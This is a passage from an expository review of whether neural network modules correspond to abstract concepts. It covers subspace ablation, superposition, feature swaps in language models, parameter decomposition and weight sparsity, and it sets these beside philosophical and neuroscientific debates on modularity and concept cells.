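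At each level, the map divides the activation space into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a remainder. For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained the map together with two simple linear readouts. One readout had to produce the right answers for task A from the first block alone, and the other had to do the same for task B from the second block. This training rewards a block for containing enough information to do its task. It doesn't directly reward the property that the later damage test measures, which is that the network fails at one task and not the other when the block is missing. (The researchers did use an estimate of the damage to choose which version of each map to keep, but they ran the final test on new trials.)

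For the two unrelated tasks in tanh networks, the dissociation score of 0.00 for groups of neurons came from ranking neurons by how much their activity varied in each task. A trained search for better groups raised the score only to 0.08, far below the 0.37 for rotations and 0.47 for linear maps. In softplus networks, rotations scored 0.73 and linear maps 0.70. Linear maps include every rotation, so the best linear map must score at least as high as the best rotation. The slightly lower score for linear maps therefore shows that the search doesn't always find the best map.

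The networks that judged either motion or colour needed the linear level, because the search found no rotation that scored much above zero. Removing the part of the network outside both modules lowered accuracy from 87% to 72% on both tasks, so the motion and colour modules appear to depend on this shared part or to share some of their information with it.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

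Saha and colleagues also applied the three levels to pretrained models of images and text. They made the training images by repainting 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings. Each image had one partner with the same content in another style and one with the same style but different content. Training moved partners with the same content close together in the first block and partners with the same style close together in the second.

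The test used 100 new scenes, each in 100 new styles, so every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. The researchers found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many had the same style and how many had the same content. The style ratio is the number of same-style neighbours in the style block divided by the number in the content block. The content ratio is the number of same-content neighbours in the content block divided by the number in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation.

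For text, the distinction was between syntax and meaning. "Whales breathe through blowholes on their heads when surfacing" has the same structure as "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting", but a different meaning. The syntax score is 0 if both blocks are equally good at finding the sentence with matching structure, and 1 if only the syntax block can find it. The meaning score works the same way, except that the task is to find a paraphrase.

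| Level | Style ratio | Content ratio | Syntax score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Rotated subspaces | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Linear subspaces | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The image results are for the network Swin-Base. Most of the other image models gave similar results, but in the ResNet family the ratios stayed close to 1 even with linear maps. According to the table's caption and the appendix, the text results are for Pythia 410M, a language model with 410 million parameters. The main text names GPT-2 XL instead, but the appendix lists different scores for that model.

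These results are weaker than those from the recurrent networks because they rest on retrieval. Saha and colleagues write in the abstract that content and style, and syntax and meaning, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but their experiments on images and text only measured which items were nearest neighbours. They list a test of behaviour as a natural next step, such as removing the content subspace to see whether a model can no longer recognise objects but can still judge textures. Until someone runs that test, we know that the two kinds of information can be separated, but not whether the models process them separately. The test matters because, in the recurrent networks, removing the direction that best predicted motion had almost no effect on behaviour.

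The researchers also trained each map on the distinction that it then found. Shuffled labels for content and style gave ratios close to 1, so the maps can't find just any distinction, but many real ones might score highly. If a linear readout can recover each of two properties along its own direction, some linear map will put those directions in separate blocks. High scores at the linear level may therefore mean little more than that both properties are easy to read from the activations. The experiment can't show that the model itself divides its work into content and style rather than, say, indoor and outdoor scenes. To show that, a method would have to find the division without labels for it.

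### Kinds of task and single concepts

These modules, if they are modules, are much coarser than the abstractions in the conjecture. Physical reasoning covers floating, bouncing, melting and dissolving. The content of an image includes every object in it, so one content subspace has to represent trees, dogs and cars. A concept such as "tree" is also used in more than one domain. In one of Han and colleagues' language tasks, a model has to supply the word "trees" to complete a list that begins with "sycamores", but a model also needs the concept to judge whether a log will float or how someone feels after falling from a branch. A network could have clear modules for language and physical reasoning while "tree" is spread across both, or has its own module that both use.

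Apart from the difference in size, a kind of task such as physical reasoning is something a network does, while an abstraction is a summary of something in the world. Some of the top neurons that two physical tasks don't share could represent particular concepts, such as density or elasticity, but Han and colleagues did not examine what individual neurons represent. The size of the modules may also vary between large networks, since *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) argues that the granularity of the training data determines how modular a language model's parameters are.

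The oldest of these studies, by Csordás and colleagues, comes closest to examining single concepts. They also applied their masks to image classifiers and found sets of weights that were each solely responsible for one class of picture. Removing such a set greatly reduced accuracy on that class. A class is about as narrow as "tree", but the networks had learned the classes from labels, so people had already decided where one class ended and the next began.

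## Is a single concept ever a module in a trained network?

A language model learns the concept of a tree from text, without labels. Many interpretability researchers think the model then represents the concept as a direction in its activations, not in a dedicated part of the network. According to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a network can also represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions overlap. Olah and colleagues had suspected this overlap, called superposition, in the car feature of InceptionV1. Superposition is the main alternative to the idea that each concept has its own module.

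### Three concepts in two neurons

A space has room for only as many directions at right angles as it has dimensions, so a layer that represents more concepts than that must let some of them overlap. The toy network of Elhage and colleagues squeezes its inputs x through a smaller layer h and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx and y = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is the direction of one concept. Suppose the concepts are "dog", "car" and "teapot", the layer has two neurons, and b is zero. The network can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

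dog = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), teapot = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network reads a concept back by taking the dot product of the activations and that concept's direction, then replacing a negative result with zero.

| Concepts present | Activations | Sums for dog, car, teapot | Final readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
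| all three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect when one concept is present, too weak when two are, and useless when all three are. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at a time. A network without enough room for every concept can also leave some out altogether, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes for the same kind of toy model.

Suppose an experimenter removes the dog direction by setting the first neuron to zero. A picture of a car alone then has activations (0, 0.87), and the reading for "car" falls from 1 to 0.75, even though the picture has no dog. Setting the second neuron to zero instead is worse, because "car" and "teapot" then both read 0.25 and the readings no longer distinguish them.

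No choice of subspaces can give three concepts a block each in a two-dimensional space, because even the most flexible linear maps that Saha and colleagues used can divide that space into at most two blocks. In general, a layer with m dimensions has at most m separate blocks. If it represents more than m concepts, the identity version fails for at least some of them, whether modules are groups of neurons or subspaces.

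The interface version requires only that later layers receive the summary. When a picture contains just a dog, the two neurons pass on "dog" and the next layer reads it without error, even though both also serve other concepts. It may also be easier for concepts to share neurons in a message than in the mechanism that computes it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that for some families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that can compute every task needs more neurons than a layer that only stores the answers.

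Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. The concepts in a real network also aren't known in advance, so researchers have to find them before testing whether each one can change without affecting the others.

### Swapping the operation, the operand and the language

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran such a test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt and grouped related features by hand. Then they changed the activations of whole groups in the original model.

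In one experiment, the model had to give the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese. The task involves an operation (find the opposite), an operand ("small") and a language. The researchers replaced the features for each of these three parts in turn.

| Variable changed | Where | Replacement | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Middle layers, at the end of the prompt | "Synonym" features for "antonym" features | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
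| Operand | Early features, at the word "small" | Heat features for size features | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Language | First few layers, at the end of the prompt | Features that detect another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The synonym and heat features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so the model must represent "opposite" and "small" in a way that does not depend on the language. Of the 27 features in the groups the languages shared, 20 were active in all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three simplified diagrams.

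In each case one variable changed and the other two stayed the same. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes the three variables and uses them, but much weaker evidence that each has its own module. A programmer might be able to switch a program's output from English to French by changing a single stored value, even if the program has no separate component for French. Evidence for an antonym module would have to come from selective damage that stopped the model from finding antonyms but not synonyms. The directions that detect the two operations don't look like separate subspaces either, since every antonym direction the researchers compared had some overlap with every synonym direction.

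The swap of operations also worked only when the researchers raised the synonym features to at least about four times their normal activation, and they used six times. The model may represent the operation in other places that the features missed. The step from "antonym" to "large" seems to depend on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words, and the method can't explain attention. Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

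The language variable may not have a single location. Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the first few layers, whereas *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) changed the output language of other models by intervening on a few features in the last layers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku contains a better candidate for a module, a feature that is active when the model has to add a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. It is active for 36 + 59, but also in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose volumes count from 1959. When the experimenters swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

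This is the kind of reuse that Csordás and colleagues did not find in small networks, which learned addition separately for each pair of inputs. But the reusable feature corresponds to only one entry in an addition table. If the model has a general concept of addition, it is spread over many such features.

### A shared format for concepts

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which describes a set of directions that many parts of Anthropic's later models seem to read. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they found the direction in the residual stream that, on average over 1,000 prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later in the text. There are more words than dimensions, so these directions have to overlap. Typically only about 25 are active at once, and overlap does little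 harm when so few are active.

The word directions often represent intermediate steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" becomes active. Swapping it for the "ant" direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. In a Chinese version of the antonym task, swapping the directions for the English words "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer" changes the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

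The same swap can also affect several computations. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers.

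Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the model's activity. They measured how the activations changed when the model was about to discuss a particular concept, and split that change into a part along the word directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation. When the model had to name something it had thought of, swapping this part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When the concept was an unspoken step in a chain of reasoning, the figures were 61% and 28%. Holding the relevant word directions fixed reduced the 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect also passed through those directions.

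These results, one experiment in particular, favour the interface version over the identity version. In that experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The information that the text is in Spanish must therefore reach the model's writing by another route. If one module held the concept "Spanish" for every purpose, the swap should have affected both tasks.

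The researchers found parts that specialise in carrying concepts. Attention heads copy information from one position in the text to another, and about 1% of those in the relevant layers are especially good at copying word directions. When the researchers switched these heads off, the model reported concepts they had planted in its activations 9% of the time, down from 54%. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% when they switched off random heads. These heads may form a module, but it transports concepts in general rather than any single one.

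The evidence for the interface version is incomplete. The method searches for directions that correspond to words, so it could hardly have found anything that people can't name. These directions also explain less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream, so the channel carries far more than these abstractions. Gurnee and colleagues identified a message that many computations use, but they did not establish where one part of the network ends and another begins. They state that they have not shown that the rest of the processing consists of modules with specific functions.

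### Looking for mechanisms in the weights

Concepts whose directions overlap may still have separate weights. In the network with three concepts and two neurons, each concept has its own column of W. If we delete the column for "dog", a picture of a dog gives no reading at all, while a picture of a car still gives exactly 1. Removing the dog direction from the activations had weakened "car" by a quarter. The three concepts can't each have a subspace, but each has its own part of the weights. (The parts still affect each other when both are in use. If a dog and a car are both present, deleting the dog column raises the reading for "car" from 0.5 to 1.)

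Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find such parts in a trained network. It treats all the weights as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

One of its developers, Lucius Bushnaq, co-wrote the original conjecture about abstractions and modules. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements:

- **Faithful:** the components add up to the weights of the original network.
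- **Minimal:** the network needs as few components as possible to produce its output for any given input.
- **Simple:** each component uses as little machinery as possible, so it extends over few layers and few directions.

Each requirement excludes some bad answers. A list of all the neurons is faithful, for example, but it is longer than necessary, and many of the neurons have several meanings. A component may be spread over several layers as long as its weights work together. Braun and colleagues argue that if a network has learned that the sky is blue, for example, one direction in the space of all possible weights would hold this fact, even if the neurons involved were scattered, and that removing that direction should make no difference when the network is processing something else.

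Their first method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input. It keeps the few highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the network's output. Braun and colleagues tested it on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first was the superposition network of Elhage and colleagues, the second computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. The method found the right components in all three, with only a small error.

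The method was too expensive for larger networks because every component takes up as much memory as the whole network. It also worked only if the researchers guessed how many components would be active at once. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made the components smaller. They divide each weight matrix into pieces of the form u vᵀ, which read one number from the activations along the direction v and write it out along the direction u. A small extra network predicts how important each piece is for a given input, with a score g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the piece by

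m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays fully on, and a piece with g = 0 can end up anywhere between on and off. Training requires the output to stay the same throughout and penalises high scores, so a piece keeps a high score only if the network really needs it. This recovered the known mechanisms in the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones.

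*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied the stochastic method to GPT-2 small using just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Suppressing two pieces active on Bryant's name made "basketball" much less likely, and suppressing one active on "Woods" did the same for "golf". Neither change had much effect on the other sentence.

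Christensen and Smith say these pieces correspond to concepts such as "golf", but the pieces appear to be narrower. After the change, GPT-2 still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so it had kept both the golfer and the sport and lost only the step from the golfer to the sport. Two sentences are also too few to show what else a piece might do, although the researchers also checked the effect on 100 artificial facts.

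The largest model decomposed on general text in this line of work has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 360 times fewer than the smallest model in which Han and colleagues found domain-level modules. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) replaced the random removals with adversarial ones, searching for the combination of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal does the most damage. This test is stricter because a set of pieces can survive most random removals and still fail when one particular combination is removed. According to a summary of the work, the result casts some doubt on subnetworks found without such a test.

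Many of the resulting pieces have a recognisable role. Two of them interact to detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Pieces in the attention layers usually extend over several heads, so the heads are a poor guide to the network's working parts. The researchers also used these findings to manually change how the model predicts emotions.

These pieces are the closest thing so far to single-concept modules that researchers have found without first listing the concepts. But a detector for "it is" performs an operation, and its output is a better candidate for an abstraction than the detector itself. This fits the interface version. The method favours this reading by design, because a piece of the form u vᵀ can pass on only one number.

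The method also can't show that networks are modular, because it assumes that they use only some of their mechanisms on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues say that without this property nobody could divide a network into separate working units, and they acknowledge that whether such mechanisms exist outside toy networks is partly a philosophical question. A decomposition always returns some set of components, so this method too needs an untrained network as a control.

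### Two networks that draw the same skull

Ordinary training may not produce cleanly separated parts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares pairs of small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour. Running the network on every pixel gives each hidden neuron an activation at every position, so a researcher can view that neuron's activations as a picture too.

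The first network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second to copy the finished picture, using gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. For a picture of a skull, the two networks' outputs are practically identical.

In the Picbreeder networks, hidden neurons often represent sensible parts of the picture, such as the features of a face, and changing one weight tends to change the whole picture in a meaningful way. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes the copies' neurons as disorganised patchworks, where changing one weight has incoherent effects. In a butterfly example from *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), the network trained by gradient descent produces a butterfly that looks right, but its internal patterns are asymmetric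 and don't reflect the butterfly's main structures. Kumar and colleagues call this a fractured entangled representation.

The comparison shows that a network can produce the right output without the abstractions that people would use to describe it, so we can't expect to find clean concepts in every capable network. But it is not evidence against a correspondence between modules and abstractions, because the two appeared together in the Picbreeder networks and were both missing from the copies. The shared-cause version predicts this pattern if something in the history of the Picbreeder networks favoured both. People on the website had no fixed target and changed their minds, much as Kashtan and Alon changed the goals of their evolving networks.

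The copies differed from the originals in their history as well as their training method, so gradient descent may not explain the result. A fairer test would use gradient descent to train a network on each of the skull's ancestors in turn. Examining only individual neurons and weights can also miss structure that lies along other directions, as happened in Saha and colleagues' tanh networks. And general concepts are much less useful to a network that draws one picture than to a language model.

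### Forcing most weights to zero

Researchers can try to prevent tangled networks by changing how they train them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit sharply reduced performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

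This resembles the effect of Clune and colleagues' penalty on connections. It gives some support to the shared-cause version, since limiting the wiring produced parts that are easier to separate and understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can interpret many of the surviving weights individually, far more than in an ordinary model with about 70 million parameters. The same weight can still belong to several circuits, so even in these models a part need not belong to only one concept.

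A weight-sparse model predicts text less well than an ordinary model, so its compact circuits may not be typical of the models people use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues start with an ordinary model and train a sparse one alongside it, together with linear maps called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. They train the sparse model and the bridges so that text prediction still works when some layers come from the sparse model and the rest from the ordinary one. An experimenter could then change a concept in the sparse model, where its circuit is visible, use a bridge to carry the change into the ordinary model, and check whether that model's answer changes in the same way.

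## What do brains show about modules and abstract concepts?

Philosophers and psychologists argued about modules in the human mind for decades before the conjecture of 2022. *The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) begins by separating two ideas of mental structure, one about contents and one about mechanisms. The linguist Noam Chomsky's "language organ", for example, consists mainly of information children are born with about possible human languages. Memory is a mechanism, and someone can have it without holding any particular belief. Fodor thinks psychology needs both ideas. Someone who says that 7 plus 12 is 19 knows facts about numbers from which the answer follows, but also needs a mechanism to work it out. Fodor's own modules are mechanisms, so, like modules in a network, they could correspond to concepts but could hardly be identical to them.

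### Modules that ignore what the mind knows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists Fodor's nine marks of a module:

- it deals with a narrow subject, such as faces or the structure of sentences;
- it runs automatically;
- the rest of the mind can't inspect its intermediate steps;
- it is fast, taking half a second or less;
- it can't use information stored elsewhere in the mind;
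- its outputs are fairly simple;
- it has a fixed basis in the brain;
- it breaks down in characteristic ways;
- it develops at a characteristic pace and in a characteristic order.

A system can lack some of these and still be a module, but the inability to use information from elsewhere, which Fodor calls informational encapsulation, is more or less essential. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. The lines go on looking unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system seems to have no access to that knowledge. Butterfill (2007), in *What Are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development*, gives an example from animals. Ken Cheng found that a lost rat uses only the geometry of its surroundings to work out where it is, although it uses other features for other purposes. Cheng explained this by a module for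 location that receives only geometric information. (Later researchers have challenged the finding.)

For simple concepts, Fodor's picture is close to the interface version. A visual module might process an image extensively and output "dog" or "chair", while the rest of the mind has no access to the intermediate steps. It would not output "proton", which is too specialised and would take too much computation.

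Fodor denies that modules do the thinking that comes afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that when people decide what to believe, any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other, so botany could bear on astronomy if someone found the connection. How well the evidence supports a belief also depends partly on the whole system of beliefs, for instance on how simple that system is. An encapsulated module can't draw on the rest of the mind, so it can't take these things into account. If Fodor is right, people use their most abstract concepts in a part of the mind that has no modules.

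Even perception may be less encapsulated than he thought. When a cough (*) replaces the start of a word, people who hear "*eel is on the axle" report "wheel", and people who hear "*eel is on the orange" report "peel". Their knowledge of axles and oranges seems to affect what they hear, though a defender of his view could say that it affects only their judgment about what they heard.

### A module for each concept

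The anthropologist Dan Sperber took the opposite position in a 1994 chapter, *The modularity of thought and the epidemiology of representations*. *In Defense of Massive Modularity* (Sperber, 2001) restates his thesis that the mind is modular throughout, with modules of all sizes, including "micromodules the size of a concept". Sperber himself calls the thesis extremist. It is the closest view in psychology to the identity version of the conjecture.

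Sperber requires less of a module than Fodor does. In *Modularity and relevance* (2005), he counts any device as a biological module if it works autonomously and has its own history, either in evolution or in the individual's life. Even short-lived cells and proteins can qualify. A cognitive module also accepts only certain inputs and has its own resources for processing them. A child could therefore acquire a dog module by learning about dogs.

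Fodor called this sort of view "modularity thesis gone mad". His main objection is that people seem to draw on anything they know when they reason, which a collection of restricted devices could not do. Sperber answers with an example. Someone who wakes up and sees that the street is wet infers that it has rained, unless she remembers that the street is washed on the first of every month and that today is the first. Fodor's question is what brings the washing schedule to mind, since something would seem to have to search through everything she knows. Sperber suggests that many modules are ready to run at any moment but the mind has resources for only some of them. The wet street and the date both make the washing schedule more salient, so the module that uses it is more likely to get resources. The mind as a whole then responds to context although no single module does. Sperber admits this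 is only a possibility that Fodor had not ruled out.

Fodor also raised what he called the input problem. If every module accepts only one kind of input, something has to send each input to the right module, and that sorting device would not be a module itself because it would have to handle every kind of input. The psychologist Clark Barrett replied that no sorting device is necessary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposes that modules put their outputs in a common pool and that each further module reacts only to what fits it, as an enzyme binds only to matching molecules. *On the input problem for massive modularity* argues that a practical version of the problem remains but affects every theory of the mind. Barrett's pool resembles the word directions that many parts of Anthropic's language models seem to read. If a mind of concept-sized modules needs such a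 pool, then even Sperber's view depends on what modules pass to one another, which is the subject of the interface version.

*Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) raises an objection that applies more directly to single concepts. To have a concept, one must be able to combine it freely with others, whatever they are about. Someone who can think that a dog is hungry and that a senator is tall can also think that the senator is hungry. The article argues that Sperber's architecture doesn't allow this. An isolated dog module would certainly make such combinations difficult. They would be less difficult if the module produced a summary that other parts of the mind could use, because those parts could combine it with other summaries without access to the process that produced it.

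### Two uses of the word "module"

Part of the disagreement is about what "module" means. One example is a device that takes any two beliefs of the form "p" and "if p, then q" and adds the belief "q". Sperber considers this a perfect module because it works like a reflex, adding "q" even when the mind has good evidence that "q" is false. Fodor does not consider it a module because it applies to beliefs on every subject. Sperber replies that Fodor is confusing the inputs a device accepts with the stored information it can consult. The device accepts inputs on any subject but consults no stored information. Sperber also thinks encapsulation is too easy to satisfy to be a useful test, since it is hard to imagine any device with access to everything the mind knows.

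Other defenders of massive modularity use the word even more broadly. Barrett and Robert Kurzban, in *Modularity in cognition*, treat a module as a mechanism specialised for some function. Steven Pinker says in *So how does the mind work* that his claim about specialisation is distinct from Fodor's about encapsulated modules, so the limits of encapsulated modules are no objection to it. Some psychologists conclude that the two sides are arguing about different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Egeland replies that most defenders of massive modularity require a module to have a narrow subject as well as a special function, and that many opponents also care about whether modules have narrow subjects. That leaves a real question about how much of the mind consists of such devices.

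Butterfill makes the more basic objection that if "module" simply means "encapsulated process", saying that lost rats use a module only names their limitation. A useful account would explain why certain properties occur together. The same objection applies to neural networks.

The 2022 conjecture defines a module as a part that interacts much more with itself than with the rest of the system, which is closer to Fodor's definition than to Barrett and Kurzban's. Encapsulation limits the information that gets into a system, and hidden intermediate steps limit what gets out, so a system with both exchanges little with its surroundings. A specialised mechanism might exchange a great deal. Finding that a brain region specialises in something is therefore good evidence for Barrett and Kurzban's kind of module but weaker evidence for the conjecture's kind.

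### Networks for language, minds and physical events

Han and colleagues took their four kinds of task for language models from brain imaging studies, which have found separate networks of regions. The language network usually lies mostly in the left hemisphere. A second network responds when people reason about what others think and feel, and a third when they reason about physical events. Mathematical and logical reasoning depends on a fourth, the multiple-demand network. These networks have the same broad layout in almost every healthy adult brain.

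The exact location of a module seems to matter less than the division into modules. In some people, language is mainly on the right, with no apparent impairment. Children who lose a whole hemisphere to surgery for epilepsy can develop close to normal abilities with the other one.

These networks are a problem for Fodor's view. Reasoning about other minds is the kind of thinking he assigned to central systems, which he expected not to have a distinct place in the brain. But a dedicated network need not be encapsulated. Someone working out why a friend is angry may need to know about football, tax law or a conversation from last year, and an image of brain activity doesn't show where that information came from.

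There is less evidence from brain damage, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds little of it for modules in high-level thought. Some researchers proposed a module for reasoning about social exchanges, but people who have trouble with such reasoning also have other social impairments. The evidence is better for perception, where damage can selectively impair face recognition or the perception of colour or motion. Even there, as Plaut's reading model showed, a double dissociation doesn't prove there are two modules.

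Brain regions also have several uses. The fusiform face area, which researchers once thought was only for faces, also responds to cars and birds. Broca's area, known for its role in speech, also helps people recognise actions and imagine movements. Conversely, Butterfill notes that detecting faces involves at least three regions with related specialities. A brain region is therefore no more reliable as a unit than a neuron in an artificial network. Two functional modules could share a region, just as two subspaces can share a layer.

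The need to save energy may also be a common cause of modules in brains, but language models don't have this need. Neural activity uses about 20% of the body's energy, and Han and colleagues explain that giving each kind of task its own neurons saves energy because most of the neurons can then stay inactive. Language models separate the same kinds of task, so saving energy can't be the only cause of this division.

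### Cells that respond to one person

A network for reasoning about minds is far too large to be a single concept. The best-known evidence about single concepts comes from epilepsy patients whose surgeons had placed electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga and colleagues described neurons that responded to one person in very different photographs. One responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her in costume, and also to her written name. A photograph and a written name look almost nothing alike, so this neuron's activity depended on the person's identity rather than on the image's appearance.

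Such neurons, called concept cells, also respond to more indirect references. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) recorded from the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, while patients read. Neurons selective for a particular noun became active again when a later pronoun referred to it. The word "she" can refer to many people, so the activity of these neurons must depend on whom the word refers to and not just on the word itself.

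A concept cell that looks like a module for one person may also respond to many things the experimenters didn't test. Suppose that a neuron responds to 1 in every 200 things a patient knows, and that an experimenter shows the patient 100 of those things. The neuron has a 39% chance of responding to at least one of them and a 30% chance of responding to exactly one. So about three quarters of the neurons that respond at all will appear to respond to only one thing. If the patient knows 20,000 people, places and objects, each of these neurons actually responds to about 100 of them.

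The recordings also don't show what would happen without the cell. Many other neurons probably respond to the same person, and the experimenters did not remove any of them. Concept cells are good evidence that brains contain the summaries that the interface version requires, but we can't yet tell from them whether a separable group of neurons produces each summary, as the identity version requires.

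In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex* (2016), Huth and colleagues scanned people's brains while they listened to hours of stories, and modelled how each small piece of cortex responded to the meanings of the words. Related meanings activated the same areas, but these areas were spread over much of the cortex in both hemispheres. This seems to count against each concept having its own small module.

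But the scanner can't distinguish many small modules packed together from neurons that each contribute to many concepts, because both could produce the same map. It measures changes in blood oxygen in volumes a few millimetres across, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons. If a micromodule had 1,000 neurons, hundreds would fit in one of these volumes, and the scan would show only their combined activity.

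### Readouts that work in new conditions

*The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) examines how a whole population of neurons represents a variable, rather than what a single neuron responds to. It uses the same test as Johnston and Fusi. A population represents a variable in an abstract format if a linear readout, which adds up the neurons' activity with fixed weights, still works in conditions it was not trained on.

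Suppose three neurons respond to pictures of dogs and cats, either near or far away. The table gives their activity in spikes per second and the score of a readout.

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near dog | 16 | 12 | 11 | 51 |
| Near cat | 8 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Far dog | 12 | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| Far cat | 4 | 8 | 11 | 11 |

An experimenter trains the readout to distinguish dogs from cats using only the near pictures. One simple method is to weight each neuron by the difference between its activity for near dogs and for near cats. The differences are 8, −4 and 2, which we can halve to get

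score = 4n₁ − 2n₂ + n₃.

Near dogs score 51 and near cats score 9, so the experimenter sets the boundary at 30. Far dogs score 49 and far cats 11, so the readout also classifies far pictures correctly, although it was trained only on near ones. Similarly, a readout of distance trained on dogs works on cats.

If we replace these neurons with four that each fire for only one of the four kinds of picture, a readout trained on near pictures will rely on the neurons for near dogs and near cats. Neither fires when the picture shows something far away, so the readout performs at chance on those pictures. Each neuron is as specialised as possible, but the population doesn't represent "dog" in an abstract format.

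The four specialised neurons do have one advantage, which is that a readout can learn any division of the four conditions. With only neurons 1 and 2 from the table, no weighted sum can separate near dogs and far cats from near cats and far dogs, because the average activity of each pair is (10, 10). Neuron 3 makes this division possible, since it fires at 11 for one pair and 9 for the other. Neuroscientists use the term shattering dimensionality for a measure of how many such divisions a linear readout can learn. There are three ways to divide four conditions into two pairs. Neurons 1 and 2 allow two of them, and adding neuron 3 allows all three without spoiling the abstract format. (In noisy neurons, a difference of only 2 spikes per second would be harder to read.)

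The three neurons still carry the animal's distance, which a summary would omit. Brains might keep such details because a population of neurons that discards everything about the individual examples can represent only one abstract variable, according to an early account of the work at the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019).

### Monkeys, patients and mice

Bernardi and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus and two areas at the front of the brain, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, while monkeys did a serial reversal-learning task. In this kind of task, an animal learns what to do and what reward to expect when it sees each picture, and then the experimenter repeatedly reverses these rules. An animal that understands the rules change together can use one surprising result to work out what to do for the other pictures.

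All three areas represented several variables at once in an abstract format. Bernardi and colleagues also found that a linear readout could recover many other variables from the same neurons, as with the three neurons in the table. The geometry changed with events in the task and with how well the monkeys performed. Simulated networks had similar representations after training.

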